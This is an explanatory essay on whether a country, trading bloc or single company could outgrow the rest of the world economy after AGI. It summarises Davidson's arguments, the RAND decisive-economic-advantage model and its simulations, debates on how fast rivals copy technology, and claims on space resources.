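Outgrowing the rest also depends on growth speeding up with size, which automation alone doesn't guarantee. The steel and robot companies described earlier grow by 10% a year whether they own a hundred robots or a million. If an automated economy doubles about every year, as Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a two-year head start would make a country four times as large as an otherwise equal rival. Once the rival had automated too, that ratio would stay the same. For the ratio to keep rising, the larger economy has to improve its technology faster, for example by running more AI researchers, and keep the improvements from the smaller one.

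### Why the leader needs half the world economy

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow without trading with other countries, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

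The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output. For one country, Davidson's precedent is the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to about 72%. The same increase would take China from 20% to two thirds. But Britain's share must have started below an eighth, and a small economy can expand by selling to a much larger world, whereas the United States would have fewer outside customers for its size.

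Even a country with more than half of world output would suffer if it stopped trading, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves their shares unchanged. An economy that doubles every year makes up such a loss in 19 months, while one that grows by 3% a year takes 37 years. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its lead. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one.

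A bloc also has to hold together. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leader and a follower after the arrival of AI that can replace human labour. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead is self-reinforcing and the follower can't realistically close it. The model's three main variables are the gaps between the two sides in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and their hardware. A fourth gap, in other capital such as factories, adjusts either quickly or slowly.

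Better AI leads to wider deployment, and wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows still wider deployment. Copying and catch-up investment work in the other direction. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change according to

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

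dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself. At λ = −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. β is the effect of deployment on technology, and ρ is the effect of technology on deployment. If both λₓ and λ_z are negative, the rivals converge when λₓλ_z is greater than βρ and diverge when it is smaller. For example, if both λ are −0.2, their product is 0.04, so the rivals converge if β and ρ are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) and diverge if both are 0.9 (βρ = 0.81).

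A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the lead, because the richer side can buy more of whatever is scarce. In that case the gap widens if

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ),

where μ is the effect of income on hardware investment and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. With λₓ and λ_h at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side 0.02, so the leader pulls away even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower.

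Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The rivals converged in about 21% of them. In 51%, the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28%, the rivals diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the rivals converged, because convergence depends on the strength of the feedbacks.

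The 51% mostly reflects an assumption about λₓ. Sytsma drew its values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations had a positive value. A positive value means that a technology lead increases itself, as it might if AI did AI research. The counts of 100-fold gaps can be split by whether λₓ was positive or negative.

| Technology lead | Simulations (approximate) | Reached a 100-fold gap | Share |
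|---|---|---|---|
| Increases itself (λₓ above 0) | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Shrinks by itself (λₓ below 0) | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

Someone who thinks copying will always erode a technology lead should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap near 5% rather than 51%, even if they accept the rest of the model. Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that AI quadruples the pace of software progress for the leader alone, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains an advantage after rivals have copied what they can. The figure of a quarter isn't based on data. METR's evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic doesn't support it, because Anthropic's rivals may be speeding up too.

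The model also measures income per head, not share of the world economy. A country with 100 times everyone else's income per head would produce about half of world output if it had 1% of the world's people, and about 9% if it had 0.1%.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's research, chips and expansion prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where technology leads shrink by themselves, but in only 12% of the cases where they don't. There may be time to act, since a shorter article by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

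### How fast followers can copy

The RAND model leaves out trade in goods and services and assumes a fixed rate of copying. Davidson considers copying the most serious objection to his argument. Even announcing a model can help rivals copy it, as with o1, and a foreign company that buys a robot can take it apart. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a rival may be able to steal a model's weights, though the rival would still need the skill to use and improve the model.

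The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, and those robots build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German factory may keep most of the profit. Washington could ban such sales, but that would cost American companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

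Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks others would copy the leader's technology too slowly to keep up. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that if AI makes the leader progress 100 times as fast as before, human engineers abroad will still need months or years to copy a product. A company that took a year would end up behind by a century of progress at the old pace. Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI as well, and that people copying a product have more clues to work from than those inventing it. Kokotajlo answered that AI even six months behind the leader's would be far too slow. Chinese models' seven-month lag is modest today, but if progress were 100 times as fast, the same lag would equal about 58 years of progress at today's pace.

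By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about how fast factories can multiply. Followers get equally good AI in time to catch up if AI software stops improving quickly while factories still need years to expand, but not if the leader can build most of the world's useful machinery within months. Current production is closer to Davidson's view. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, output would take five years to reach 16 million a year. But people still run those factories, and Kokotajlo's argument is about factories run by superintelligent AI.

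If AI spreads quickly but factories don't, the country that leads in AI may not grow the most. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still lead in industry.

### Foreign chip makers and tax authorities

The leader would also need companies it doesn't control. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson points out that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the follower instead, so it might be able to demand a large part of the profits. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it, or paying its suppliers to help build rival machines in less than six months. ASML needed decades to develop its machines, so his argument assumes AI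 will be extraordinarily good at engineering before the leader has expanded its chip supply.

Governments could claim a share as well. If an American company makes robots in Germany, the output counts as German GDP and Germany can tax it. But taxes that pay for consumption slow a machine economy's growth. By Binder's figures, a machine economy that reinvests only half its output grows 8-fold in five years instead of 32-fold. Governments may therefore be reluctant to impose such taxes unless others do too.

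Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. Each of those countries would then have something the leader needs.

### Unclaimed resources

The second route Davidson describes is to take resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that controlled the rest could build an economy far larger than any on Earth.

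Expanding into space would increase the leader's share of world output only if the contest for resources there were close to winner-takes-all. If a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the new resources, its share stays at 60%. If it gets 90% of them, its share moves toward 90% as space comes to dominate production. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90% of world output. Once technology stops improving, other countries can copy it and catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90% of the solar system's energy, it will keep that advantage even after they copy its technology.

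Davidson leaves open whether the first country into space could take nearly everything. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, he and the space researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. A country that arrives early could claim scarce orbits and build with material already in space. But rivals could jam or hack its spacecraft or attack its launch sites, so dominating launch capacity wouldn't guarantee almost complete control of space. The law is also unsettled. The Space Review reports that 70 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords on the use of space, but the accords aren't a treaty, and China and Russia have declined to join.

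### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its rivals and then buying up most of the world's compute. No company is close to this, since even OpenAI had only about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before it lost the monopoly. The world's stock is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of it, more than the four largest hyperscalers together plan to spend in 2026, and nine months left to grow. If its machines double in number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. If they double every year, which Davidson considers more realistic soon after AGI, it ends up with $1.7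 trillion. At that rate it would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing.

 

Davidson considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he still finds it "strikingly plausible". A company starts with far less capital than a large country and depends on governments that have strong reasons to stop it. Its one advantage is that it can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a country's companies compete to make such sales. Since publishing the essay, Davidson has come to find the idea somewhat more plausible, because he thinks the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI, which could make its machines multiply faster.

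Governments have already shown that they can restrain an AI company. Binder notes that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. A company that tried to build most of the world's factories would be much easier to notice, and its mines, power stations and data centres would all be somewhere a government could send police. The company would have a better chance of succeeding with a government's support, but that government could then demand a large share of its output and a say in how the company used the rest.
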